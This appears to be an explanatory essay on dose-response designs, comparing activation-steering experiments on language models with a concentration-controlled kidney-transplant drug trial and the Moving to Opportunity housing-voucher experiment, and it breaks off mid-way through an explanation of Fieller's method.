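# Dose-response designs for causal claims about language model behaviour

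## What a dose-response experiment on a language model is

A dose-response experiment gives a treatment in several amounts and measures how the outcome changes. Pharmacologists use the design to find out how much of a drug is needed to help and how much does harm. Researchers have recently run the same kind of experiment on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The treatment is a change to the numbers inside the model while it processes a text, and the outcome is how often a behaviour appears in the model's output. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compares models by their EC50, a term from pharmacology for the dose that gives half of the maximum effect.

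Suppose a user tells a chat model, "I've had a mild headache for two days." Sometimes the model replies that the user should see a doctor, and sometimes it suggests rest and water. A researcher suspects that a representation of worry inside the model affects which reply it gives. To test this, she has to locate that representation, increase its strength by known amounts, and count how often the model recommends a doctor at each strength.

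### The residual stream and the steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* how each layer reads from this list, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the list is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. The values at a given layer are the model's activations there, and together they form a vector, written h, with a length and a direction.

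Since the layers communicate by addition, an experimenter can add something of her own, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. The usual choice is a steering vector, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, set out the common recipe. Collect texts that show the concept and texts that don't. Run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

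v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the texts with the concept, and μ₋ is the mean over the texts without it. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single texts and leaves the differences between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the researcher's worried messages mention hospitals more often than her calm ones, her worry vector will also partly represent hospitals. The method can work with very little data. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, built a working vector from one pair of prompts, "Love" minus "Hate".

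The intervention itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

The model runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where the experimenter's code replaces h with h', and then the run continues. The coefficient α is the nominal dose, the amount the experimenter sets. At zero nothing changes, and a negative value pushes h away from the concept. Turner and colleagues point out that α is continuous, whereas prompts are discrete. An experimenter can ask a model to be worried or very worried, but nobody knows whether the second request is twice the dose of the first.

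The researcher rescales her vector to a length of one and chooses a baseline of 0 and two doses, 2 and 4. As a control, she also adds a random vector of the same length at a dose of 4, to see what any push of that size would do.

### Reading and pushing along the same direction

Researchers can also use the same vector to measure the concept. To get a probe reading, they multiply each number in the activations h by the matching number in v, add up the products, and divide by the length of v. The result, called the projection, is how far the activations lie along the direction, and researchers take it as an estimate of how strongly the concept is present. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) use this projection as their basic measurement, with one direction for each of seventeen disease categories, and they steer with the same directions.

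It isn't obvious that one direction can both measure a concept and modify it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims within it: that a linear probe can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can modify it. Earlier theoretical work showed that the same direction can do both, given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. But the proof covers only a model's last layer, and experimenters mostly steer in the middle layers, where Turner and colleagues found steering most effective. Some concepts also don't form a line. Models encode the days of the week, for instance, as a circle. Experimenters therefore need to check, for each model, layer and concept, whether a direction that measures the concept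 well also modifies it well.

There is also a trap in the arithmetic. When v has length one, the reading after the intervention is

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α

When a researcher injects a dose of 4 at a layer, her reading at that layer rises by exactly 4. This would happen even if no later layer used the direction, so the rise is not evidence that the model uses it. Readings at later layers are more informative because those layers can shrink or amplify the injected change. Elhage and colleagues describe information as persisting in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it, and they report hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read.

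The nominal dose is therefore distinct from the achieved exposure, which is the level of the internal variable measured after the intervention. They differ in the same way as the milligrams of a drug in a tablet and its concentration in the blood. Suppose the researcher reads the worry direction again ten layers later and gets 1.0 at baseline, 2.2 at a dose of 2, and 2.8 at a dose of 4. Doubling the nominal dose from 2 to 4 increased the rise in exposure over baseline by only half, from 1.2 to 1.8.

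### Why a reading alone does not show a cause

The researcher steers the model because a correlation between worry readings and advice would not show that the worry direction affects the advice. Across a thousand ordinary conversations, high readings would probably go with advice to see a doctor. But a message about chest pain both raises the reading and calls for a doctor, so the model might give the same advice even if it never used the worry direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probes as a source of hypotheses that an intervention must then confirm.

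A large change in a reading taken from a real model can go with a small change in the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and used a second network to split the model's activations into small components. They then removed components and counted how many of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing sixteen components that weighed heavily in the probe but did not especially affect the model's output flipped 6% of the answers. Removing sixteen that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped 13%, and removing a larger set of that kind flipped 27%. Removing random components flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only components changed the probe's reading most, by nearly five times as much. This is one probe in one model, and the difference in flipped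 answers was smaller when they chose the components on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, at 12% for the shared components and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a more extreme case. One medical model in their set gave the same answer letter for about 98% of the clinical notes and scored 6.2% on a seventeen-way question, barely above guessing. Yet its internal readings separated the right disease category from the wrong ones more sharply than those of any other model they measured. Someone who had only the readings would have predicted that the model was excellent at diagnosis. When they added the direction for the right category at a suitable layer, the probability of the correct answer rose from 0.062 to 0.135. This showed that the direction could affect the answer, which the readings alone had left unresolved.

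Setting the dose by design removes the chest-pain problem, because the researcher runs the same headache message at doses 0, 2 and 4. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states that in a simple network, a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine every activation and the output. If the output changes between dose 0 and dose 4, the added vector changed it. Drug trials can rarely hold everything except the dose constant, because taking one dose slightly changes the patient who takes the next. Most trials therefore give different doses to different people and rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

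Researchers often find a correlation first and then intervene to test whether it is causal. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that the activation of a "blissful" vector on an activity's description correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred that activity. To test for a causal effect, they added the vector while the model processed some of the descriptions. This raised the preference scores of those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players.

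However, the experiment shows only that adding this vector changes the behaviour. The control is needed to support the further claim that the worry in the vector causes the change, rather than the vector's hospital content or simply the disturbance to the model.

### Response rates and confidence intervals

The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random, appends it, and repeats. This is why the headache message gets different replies even though the network is deterministic. One early draw can send a reply towards the doctor or towards the glass of water, so a single run at each dose would reveal very little. Experimenters therefore report a response rate, the share of runs at one dose in which the behaviour occurs. Turner and colleagues, for example, generated 1,000 completions without steering and 1,000 for each steering vector,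 and had another model judge whether each was about the intended topic.

When a behaviour comes down to one token, a researcher can measure it from the model's probabilities without sampling any replies. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It used questions with two lettered answers, which allowed a direct comparison of the model's probabilities for the two letters. But advice to see a doctor can be worded in many ways, so the researcher has to generate replies and count how many contain it.

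She runs the message 100 times in each condition, with these (invented) results:

| Condition | Nominal dose | Reading ten layers later | Replies advising a doctor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1.0 | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |
| Worry vector | 2 | 2.2 | 31 of 100 | 23% to 41% |
| Worry vector | 4 | 2.8 | 48 of 100 | 38% to 58% |
| Random vector | 4 | 1.1 | 22 of 100 | 15% to 31% |

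The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions. The 48 replies in 100 runs give an estimate of the true rate, which is the rate she would approach if she kept running the message at that dose forever. Another hundred runs might give 44 or 53. If she repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% describes how the method performs over many repetitions. People often read it as the probability that the true rate lies between 38% and 58%, but strictly that is incorrect. More runs narrow the interval, but slowly. With 192 such replies in 400 runs, the rate would still be 48% and the interval would be 43% to 53%, so halving the width takes four times as many runs.

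The interval accounts only for random variation from sampling. It doesn't account for mistakes by the person or program scoring the replies, or show what the model would do with a message about a sore knee. She cares about the difference in rates between the higher dose and the baseline, which is 28 percentage points. The four intervals don't directly give the uncertainty in that difference, so it needs its own interval.

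### What a dose of 4 amounts to

The higher dose raised the rate by 28 points, and the random vector barely changed it. Whether a dose of 4 is small or large depends on the length of the vector and the scale of the model's activations, both of which vary enormously.

The size of a push is the coefficient multiplied by the vector's length. The researcher's worry vector had a length of 10 before she rescaled it to one. Without rescaling, a coefficient of 4 would have given a push of 40 instead of 4. Kelkar and colleagues also scale their vectors to length one, while the plain difference of means keeps its original length. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that, at a coefficient of 3, the model's output collapsed under a vector for deference but not under one for autonomy. The paper concludes that the direction of a push matters as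 well as its size. That may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because the deference vector was 2.7 times as long and so gave a larger push at the same coefficient.

Even after the vector is rescaled, the effect of a given coefficient depends on the model. Kelkar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 27B at a coefficient of 2000 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B at 200, because activations at the steered layer are much smaller in Qwen. One of their vectors made Qwen repeat a single phrase at 500, while another at 2000 led Gemma to disagree politely about John Locke. The coefficients alone would therefore mislead a reader about which output was more disrupted.

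The mismatch can also hide an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took a dose that steers an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it unchanged to a small Gemma model. It changed 13 of 1,624 answers, while a random vector changed 12. The dose was only 0.02 of the typical difference between disease categories in the Gemma model, so this result doesn't show that the direction has no effect there. At 0.55 of that difference, 118 answers changed.

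A dose gets its meaning from an anchor, a quantity measured inside the model. The dose can be expressed in units of the anchor or matched to it. Four kinds of anchor are in use, and the researcher could apply any of them to her dose of 4.

- The typical size of activations: if the residual-stream vector at her layer has an average length of 80, her dose is 5% of it, which is how Sofroniew and colleagues state their steering strengths.
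- The vector's own natural range: her worried and calm texts lie 10 apart along the direction, so the dose covers 0.4 of the gap.
- The reading after the dose: worry ten layers later went from 1.0 to 2.8, and she can plot the response rate against that reading in place of the coefficient.
- A shift that occurs without steering: if the reading at her layer rises by 3 when the user adds that his father died of a stroke, the dose is a third larger than a change that an ordinary conversation can bring about.

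The same push is five per cent of the activation norm and two fifths of the distance between calm and worried text. It sounds smaller when described as a share of the norm. The two figures are compatible because most of an activation's length has nothing to do with worry.

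## A transplant drug trial that assigned blood levels instead of doses

The same dose also produces different levels of exposure in different patients. Mycophenolate mofetil helps stop the immune system from attacking a transplanted kidney. The body turns it into mycophenolic acid, which keeps white blood cells from multiplying. The standard adult dose is 1,000 mg twice a day. Van Hest (2006) reports in *Individualisation of mycophenolate mofetil therapy* that some patients on that dose have ten times the exposure to the acid that others have.

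Van Gelder (1999), in *A randomized double-blind, multicenter plasma concentration controlled study*, randomly assigned patients to target blood levels, and doctors adjusted each patient's dose to reach the target. Pharmacologists call this a randomized concentration-controlled trial.

### How one dose becomes many blood levels

The concentration of the acid usually peaks within an hour of a dose and then falls, sometimes with a second, smaller peak. Pharmacologists summarise this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the average concentration multiplied by the number of hours. A patient who averages 2 mg per litre over the twelve hours between doses has an AUC of 24 mg·h/L. The AUC depends on the dose and on how fast the body removes the drug:

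AUC = amount of drug ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the body empties of the drug per hour. A 1,000 mg dose yields 739 mg of the acid. Van Hest built a model from the blood samples of 140 patients in the trial and estimated a typical clearance of 33 litres per hour. A typical AUC is therefore 739 ÷ 33, or about 22. Patients with more albumin, a blood protein that binds the acid, clear it more slowly. In the model, a patient with 50 grams of albumin per litre instead of 30 has a clearance of 18 litres per hour, so the same dose gives her an AUC of 41.

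### Steering patients towards a target

Van Gelder's team randomly assigned 154 adults with new kidneys to a target AUC of 16.1, 32.2 or 60.6. The three groups started on 450, 950 and 1,700 mg twice a day, respectively. On nine days over the next twenty weeks, staff took a series of blood samples from each patient to estimate the AUC. An algorithm then issued coded advice on the next dose, which kept the trial double-blind.

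The doses soon spread out within each arm. Van Hest reports that by day 140, doses in the middle arm ranged from 400 to 1,950 mg. At least one patient in the low arm was taking 950 mg, more than twice the smallest dose in the middle arm.

Patients' exposure was above target in all three arms. Exposure to the acid tends to rise by at least 30 to 50% in the months after a transplant even if the dose stays the same, and in this trial it kept rising although the average dose fell after day 21. A target AUC is therefore itself a nominal dose, which can differ from the exposure achieved. The comparison between the arms is still fair because the trial assigned the targets at random. But the rejection rate in the 16.1 arm corresponds to an exposure above 16.1, and estimating an effect per unit of AUC requires the levels that patients reached.

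Attempts to control exposure can also fail. In *Comparing mycophenolate mofetil regimens for de novo renal transplant recipients*, Van Gelder, Silva and colleagues (2008) report that their dose-adjustment scheme didn't work, partly because doctors were reluctant to change doses by much. If two arms end up with similar exposures, comparing them can't show whether exposure matters. Le Meur and colleagues had more success in a French trial of 137 patients. After one month, the median AUC was 45.0 in the concentration-controlled group and 30.9 in the fixed-dose group, and the concentration-controlled group had fewer rejections.

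### Rejections followed exposure and withdrawals followed dose

Van Gelder's team could analyse 150 of the patients. The table gives their results over six months, with Wilson intervals for the rejection rates.

| Target AUC (mg·h/L) | Rejection, confirmed by biopsy | 95% confidence interval | Withdrawal because of adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.1 | 14 of 51 (27.5%) | 17% to 41% | 4 of 51 (7.8%) |
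| 32.2 | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 7% to 28% | 11 of 47 (23.4%) |
| 60.6 | 6 of 52 (11.5%) | 5% to 23% | 23 of 52 (44.2%) |

The middle and high arms differ by a single rejection, and the trial is far too small to distinguish them. Testing for a trend across all three arms is more informative. The Cochran–Armitage test, a standard trend test for ordered groups, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the targets made no difference to rejection, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 4% of the time.

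FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), also known as ICH E4, accepts this kind of evidence. American, European and Japanese drug regulators agreed on the text. In the usual design it describes, the parallel dose-response trial, researchers randomly assign patients to several fixed doses. It recommends at least two doses in addition to a placebo. A significant upward slope across the doses is evidence that the drug works, even if no two doses differ significantly from each other. Testing several doses also protects against missing an effect when the curve turns downward at high doses.

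The guideline warns that researchers too often discover at the end of a trial that all their doses were too high, or that none was high enough. When every dose is too high, the slope is flat, and only a placebo arm can show that the drug had an effect. Van Gelder's trial had no placebo arm, so it could show a slope but not how many rejections the drug prevents compared with no drug.

The team also tested which measurement on a patient best predicted what happened to him. They ran separate regressions on his median AUC, his median concentration just before a dose, and his average dose. These are the p-values:

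| Outcome | AUC | Concentration before a dose | Average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.082 |
| Withdrawal because of adverse events | 0.434 | 0.512 | below 0.001 |

Rejection was associated with exposure (AUC), and withdrawal with dose. But a small p-value for AUC and a larger one for dose don't by themselves show that AUC is the better predictor of rejection. Hale, Nicholls and colleagues (1999) compared the predictors directly in a three-target trial of the same drug. They ran regressions that each included AUC and one other variable, and found that the other variable then predicted little.

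The result for withdrawals is harder to interpret. The random assignment shows that aiming for a higher AUC made more patients withdraw, but not whether the tablets or the blood level was the cause, because both rose from arm to arm. Timing may have hidden part of a link with AUC, since exposure rose during the study and patients who withdrew early left before their levels had climbed. The AUC of mycophenolic acid may also be the wrong measurement for this outcome, even if it is the right one for another, because it doesn't include a by-product of the drug that, Van Hest notes, other researchers have linked to stomach and bowel problems.

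### The Emax curve

Rejection fell by 12.6 points from the low arm to the middle arm, and by only 3.4 points from the middle arm to the high one. Pharmacologists usually describe a response that levels off like this with the Emax curve:

E = E0 + Emax · D^h / (ED50^h + D^h)

D is the dose, or the exposure if the researcher measured it, and E is the outcome at that D. E0 is the outcome without the drug. Emax is the largest change the drug can produce, and it is negative when the drug lowers a rate. ED50 is the D that produces half that change, and it is called the EC50 when D is a concentration. The exponent h sets how steep the curve is around its midpoint.

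Hale and colleagues supply numbers for this drug. They found half of the maximum benefit at an AUC of 15, and near that point each extra unit of AUC added 4% of the maximum. The slope of the fraction D^h / (ED50^h + D^h) at its midpoint is h / (4 · ED50). Setting this equal to 0.04 with an ED50 of 15 gives an h of 2.4. The three targets in the trial then correspond to these shares of the maximum benefit:

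- AUC 16.1: 788 / (665 + 788) = 54%
- AUC 32.2: 4,158 / (665 + 4,158) = 86%
- AUC 60.6: 18,964 / (665 + 18,964) = 97%

Here 665 is 15 to the power 2.4, and the other numbers are the targets raised to the same power. The first doubling of the target adds 32 points of benefit, and the second increase, which is nearly a doubling, adds 10.

With an E0 of 48% and an Emax of minus 38 points, the curve gives rejection rates of 27%, 15% and 11%, very close to the observed ones. This is weak support for the curve, because E0 and Emax were fitted to those same three rates and the true exposures were above the targets. The trial also had no placebo arm, so it couldn't measure E0 directly. In the earlier trials that van Hest cites, 40.8% of patients who took a placebo or an older drug had a rejection, so 48% may well be too high.

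### What the spread in exposure does to sample size

The curve also shows how assigning doses instead of blood levels can shrink the difference between arms. If everyone in one arm reaches an AUC of 16.1 and everyone in another reaches 32.2, the arms get 54% and 86% of the maximum benefit, a gap of 32 points. Now suppose each arm gets a fixed dose instead, and a third of its patients reach half the intended AUC, a third reach it exactly and a third reach double. The average benefits become 53% and 79%, a gap of 26 points.

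A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a gap half as large. By the same rule, it needs about one and a half times as many if the gap shrinks from 32 points to 26. If the exposures span a tenfold range, with a third of the patients at about a third of the intended AUC and another third at about three times it, the gap is 19 points and the trial needs 2.8 times as many patients as it would for a 32-point gap.

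Lilly Sanathanan, who directed a research planning staff at the FDA, reached a similar figure. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that in one scenario she presented at a conference, a dose-response trial needed about two and a half times as many patients as a concentration-controlled one. She and Carl Peck argued in 1991 that trials which assign doses also give biased estimates of how the effect depends on concentration. Endrenyi and Zha (1994) re-examined this claim in *Comparative efficiencies of randomized concentration- and dose-controlled clinical trials*. Such bias can arise, as in the example above, when averaging over patients with different exposures makes the curve look flatter than it is for any one patient.

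How many subjects a trial saves by assigning blood levels depends on how much those levels vary among patients given the same dose. According to FDA's guideline, a concentration-response study may "in principle" need fewer subjects, but only where this variation is large. The blood tests also offset some of the saving.

### What a gradient adds to a causal claim

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had to judge causes without random assignment, since nobody could assign people to smoke. His lecture *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal, and the fifth was a gradient. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. The death rate also rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked, and Hill thought this added a great deal to the simpler comparison between smokers and non-smokers.

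A dose-response relationship strengthens a causal claim by making rival explanations harder to find. A trait that merely distinguishes smokers from non-smokers could explain the difference between the two groups, but not why forty cigarettes a day are worse than ten. To explain that, a rival cause would also have to increase with the number of cigarettes smoked.

Some rival causes rise with the exposure. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives the example of alcohol and tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may become more common as drinking increases because heavier drinkers live in more crowded conditions, and the crowding would produce a gradient even if alcohol had no effect. A missing gradient doesn't rule out a cause either, since a cause such as an allergen may have no effect below a threshold.

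Random assignment removes the problem of crowding, because chance doesn't give higher doses to people in crowded homes. But it protects only comparisons between the randomly assigned groups. Suppose researchers give everyone 1,000 mg and afterwards sort the patients by the AUC they reached. In van Hest's data, patients whose new kidneys were filtering poorly on day 3 cleared the acid 34% faster than the others. These patients included 21 of the 23 who needed dialysis in the first week. The low-AUC group would therefore contain more patients with poorly filtering kidneys. If those kidneys were also more prone to rejection, low exposure and rejection would go together even if the drug had no effect. In its guideline, the FDA raises the same objection to blood-level analyses of fixed-dose trials, though it still considers them useful for planning the next study.

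In the concentration-controlled trial, patients who cleared the acid quickly got larger doses, and random assignment spread patients with poor kidney function across the arms. This protects the comparison of 14 rejections in 51 patients with 6 in 52. It doesn't fully protect the p-value below 0.001, because that regression used the AUC each patient reached, which also varied within the arms for reasons that random assignment didn't control. The trend across the arms is weaker evidence statistically, with a p-value of 0.04, but it is a safer basis for a causal claim. The case for a target range remains modest. *Model-informed AUC-guided monitoring of enteric-coated mycophenolate sodium* reports that a 2025 guideline strongly recommends an AUC between 30 and 60 for kidney patients but rates the evidence as low-certainty.

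### Coefficients as doses, readings as blood levels

The researcher with the worry vector could copy the concentration-controlled design, with the coefficient as the dose and the probe reading as the blood level. Since a coefficient of α raises the reading at the steered layer by exactly α, she can bring every message to a reading of t by setting

α = t − h · v

If the reading is 1 for a headache message and 5 for a chest-pain message, she needs a coefficient of 5 for the first and 1 for the second to reach a target of 6. She hits the target exactly at that layer, so she needs no algorithm to approach it. In later layers, the readings may drift apart again, as the patients' levels drifted above their targets.

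She can also repeat the mistake of sorting by the level reached. If she gives every message a coefficient of 4 and groups the runs by their readings ten layers later, the chest-pain messages will be concentrated in the top group, and the model would advise those users to see a doctor anyway.

Every tablet of mycophenolate mofetil delivers the same active molecule, and the blood test measures that molecule. The parallel fails because the researcher's vector may contain hospitals as well as worry, and doubling the coefficient doubles both. The response rate will climb with the dose whichever of the two the model is responding to, so the hospital content is a confounder that increases in proportion to the dose. Neither more doses of the same vector nor random assignment can separate the two. To do that, she needs a different vector that contains the hospitals without the worry.

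## A housing voucher experiment and the effect per unit of exposure

In the transplant trial, random assignment protected the comparison between target groups but not the estimate per unit of blood level, because that estimate depended on the levels patients reached. Economists met the same problem in a housing experiment and solved it by using only the part of the difference in exposure that random assignment caused.

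In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development held a lottery from 1994 to 1997 for poor families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some families won counselling about the move and a voucher towards the rent of a private flat, which for the first year they could use only in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%. Others won an ordinary voucher that they could use anywhere, and a control group got no new help. In *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*, Kling, Liebman and Katz (2007) surveyed 4,248 households in 2002, four to seven years after the lottery.

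Many families offered a voucher didn't use it. Take-up ranged from 32% for restricted vouchers in Chicago to 77% for ordinary ones in Los Angeles. Some families who moved went to neighbourhoods that were only slightly less poor.

| Group | Moved with the voucher | Average neighbourhood poverty | Adults' mental health compared with control (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted voucher | 47% | 33% | +0.079 (0.030) |
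| Ordinary voucher | 60% | 35% | +0.029 (0.033) |
| Control | none | 45% | 0 |

The poverty figure is an average over all of a family's addresses since the lottery. Mental health is an index of five measures, such as distress and sleep, in units of the control group's standard deviation. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives 0.02 to 0.14 for the restricted voucher.

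### From the offer to an effect per point of poverty

Obesity was 4.8 percentage points less common among adults in the restricted-voucher group than in the control group, and 47% of the voucher group moved. If the offer had no effect on families who stayed, the whole difference came from those who moved, and moving reduced obesity among them by 4.8 ÷ 0.47, or about 10 percentage points.

The same division works when the exposure has many levels. Write a person's mental health as

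Y = c + γW + U

Here W is the poverty rate of her neighbourhood, γ is the effect of one unit of W, c is a constant and U is everything else that affects her mental health. Average this over the voucher group and over the control group, and subtract:

difference in Y = γ × (difference in W) + difference in U

The lottery made the two groups alike on average, so U doesn't differ between them unless the voucher itself changed it. If it didn't, the last term is zero and

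γ = (difference in Y) ÷ (difference in W)

For the restricted voucher, the effect per unit of W is 0.079 ÷ (0.33 − 0.45), or −0.66. One unit of W is the whole range from 0% to 100% poverty, so a ten-percentage-point fall in poverty improves mental health by 0.066 standard deviations.

The calculation never compares people who ended up in poor neighbourhoods with people who ended up in better ones. Economists call the lottery result an instrumental variable. Imbens and Angrist (1994) define this as a variable that is independent of the outcomes people would have with and without the treatment, but correlated with whether they take it.

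Kling and colleagues used all three groups in all five cities, which gives fifteen average outcomes and fifteen average poverty rates. They measured each average relative to its city's mean, fitted a line through the fifteen points, and took its slope as the estimate. This procedure is called two-stage least squares because it first predicts each person's exposure from her city and group, then regresses the outcome on that prediction. The table gives their results for a ten-point fall in poverty, next to estimates from an ordinary regression on the control families. Positive numbers are improvements. The girls and boys were 15 to 20 years old.

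| Outcome | Estimate from the lottery (standard error) | Estimate from control families only (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, mental health | +0.062 (0.024) | −0.013 (0.017) |
| Girls, mental health | +0.184 (0.050) | −0.099 (0.061) |
| Girls, all outcomes | +0.090 (0.026) | +0.003 (0.028) |
| Boys, physical health | −0.107 (0.049) | +0.084 (0.035) |
| Boys, all outcomes | −0.080 (0.028) | +0.013 (0.023) |

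The experimental and non-experimental estimates for boys' physical health have opposite signs, and each is statistically significant. Comparing control families across neighbourhoods would suggest that low poverty is good for boys' health, while the lottery suggests that it is bad. *Beyond Treatment Effects* (Liebman, Katz and Kling, 2004) concludes from such conflicts that the non-experimental estimates are unreliable and that even the direction of their bias is hard to guess.

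There are reasons to discount the lottery estimates somewhat too. The article's table includes only the eight of nineteen indices with p-values below 0.05, and selecting estimates this way tends to exaggerate them. Boys in the voucher groups also had more behaviour problems before the lottery than boys in the control group. And the experiment found no clear effect on adults' economic self-sufficiency, with an estimate of 0.017 for the restricted voucher and a standard error of 0.031. Harding, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Contradictory Experimental and Non-Experimental Estimates of Neighborhood Effects on Economic Outcomes* that non-experimental studies, by contrast, find robust neighbourhood effects on adults.

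Kling and colleagues call their fifteen-point plots evidence of a dose-response relationship, since the outcomes changed more where poverty fell more. Part of this evidence comes from comparing cities, and families were not randomly assigned to cities. If Chicago families respond differently to a ten-point fall than Los Angeles families do, the slope mixes that difference with the effect of the dose. Kling and colleagues describe the points as consistent with a straight line, but they report the p-value of the test only as "less than 0.30", so it could be very small. They also tried curves and thresholds and found no sign of either, though they say the experiment had little power to detect them.

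### Moving house changes more than the neighbourhood

The ratio estimates γ only if the voucher affects the outcome solely through the exposure in the denominator. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this. A family that moves may get a flat without damp, lose touch with a grandmother who looked after the children, or pay a different rent. These all belong to U, and the voucher changes them.

Suppose the better flats alone raised the restricted group's mental health by 0.03. Then only 0.049 of the 0.079 came from the neighbourhood, and the true effect of a ten-point fall in poverty is 0.041 instead of 0.066. The error would be larger if the vouchers had reduced poverty less. With a fall of 3 points instead of 12, the same 0.03 would add 0.10 to the estimate, because the calculation divides the total effect, including the part from better flats, by the fall in poverty.

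Having two kinds of voucher lets us check whether moving itself had an effect. More families moved with the ordinary voucher (60% against 47%), but neighbourhood poverty fell further with the restricted one (12 points against 10). If moving itself produced the benefit, adults with ordinary vouchers should have gained more. They gained less (0.029 against 0.079), although the difference could be due to chance. Kling and colleagues made the same comparison across all the cities by putting poverty and voucher use into one regression. For adult mental health, the estimated effect of a ten-point fall in poverty was 0.135 (standard error 0.060), and that of moving itself was −0.17 (0.13). This is some evidence that the benefit came from the neighbourhood rather than the move, but the poverty estimate was less precise, with a standard error two and a half times as large as before.

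Even if the neighbourhood is responsible, poverty may not be the feature that matters. In the restricted group, 70% of adults considered their streets safe at night, compared with 56% in the control group, and fewer had recently seen people selling or using drugs. Kling and colleagues therefore treat the poverty rate as a stand-in for a single scale of neighbourhood quality. Their γ is the combined effect of lower neighbourhood poverty and everything that comes with it, and their leading explanation for the mental health gains is that families no longer lived in fear of violence. A programme that raised incomes on a street without reducing violence might achieve much less than one would predict from γ. Aliprantis (2014) goes further in *Assessing the Evidence on Neighborhood Effects from Moving to Opportunity*, arguing that the programme's treatment effects aren't evidence about neighbourhood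 effects at all.

### What the ratio averages over

The derivation assumed that γ is the same for everyone at every level of poverty. In *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, Angrist and Imbens showed that when the effect varies, the ratio estimates a weighted average of the effects of single steps in exposure. The weight on each step is proportional to the number of people whom the assignment moves across it.

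Suppose that, of every 100 families offered a voucher, the offer moves 40 from above 40% neighbourhood poverty to below it, 30 across the 30% line and 10 across the 20% line. A family that goes from 45% to 15% is counted at all three lines. Suppose also that crossing these lines improves mental health by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. The average gain is (40 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 0.07, the average family crosses 0.8 lines, and the ratio is 0.0875 per line. If the offer instead moved 40 families across all three lines, the ratio would be 0.117, even though the effect of crossing each line would be the same. Families that the offer doesn't move across any line have no weight in either ratio.

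Angrist and Imbens applied this to schooling and pay. American pupils usually had to start school in the autumn of the year they turned six and could leave at sixteen, so those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. Among men born in the 1920s, those with birthdays in the first quarter had 0.176 fewer years of school than those born in the last quarter, and earned 0.9% less per week. The ratio of the pay gap to the schooling gap gives a return of 5.3% per year of school, with a standard error of 2.0 points. For men born in the 1930s, the return is 8.9%, with a standard error of 2.1. Most of the weight falls on the years between eighth and twelfth grade, and at most about 2% of the men finished eleventh grade because of their birthday. The 1930s estimate puts more weight on college years, which tend to pay better. Angrist and Imbens suggest this as a reason that estimate is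 higher, though the difference between the two is also small enough to be chance.

Their result requires that the assignment not raise some people's exposure while lowering others'. A policy might lead two pupils to finish high school for every one it leads to drop out, with finishing adding twice as much to the dropouts' earnings. Average earnings wouldn't change, and the ratio would be zero, even though finishing school benefits everyone. Researchers can't check this condition person by person, because they see each pupil under only one assignment.

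An average can also hide groups that respond differently. The voucher helped girls and harmed boys by similar amounts, so the overall index for all young people hardly changed. Age may matter as well. Chetty, Hendren and Katz later used tax records in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* to show that moving raised college attendance and earnings for children who were under 13 when they moved.

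### When the exposure barely moves

The numerator and denominator of the ratio both contain sampling error. When the denominator is close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio enormously or flips its sign. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimated ratio. This is a problem because, as Lye and Hirschberg explain in *Ratios of Parameters*, a ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no finite mean or variance. They prefer a method that Fieller published in 1954, and Hirschberg and Lye (2017) show how to apply it to instrumental-variable estimates in *Inverting the indirect*.

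Fieller's method avoids the division. Pick any candidate value g for the effect. If g is right, then

(difference in Y) − g × (difference in W)

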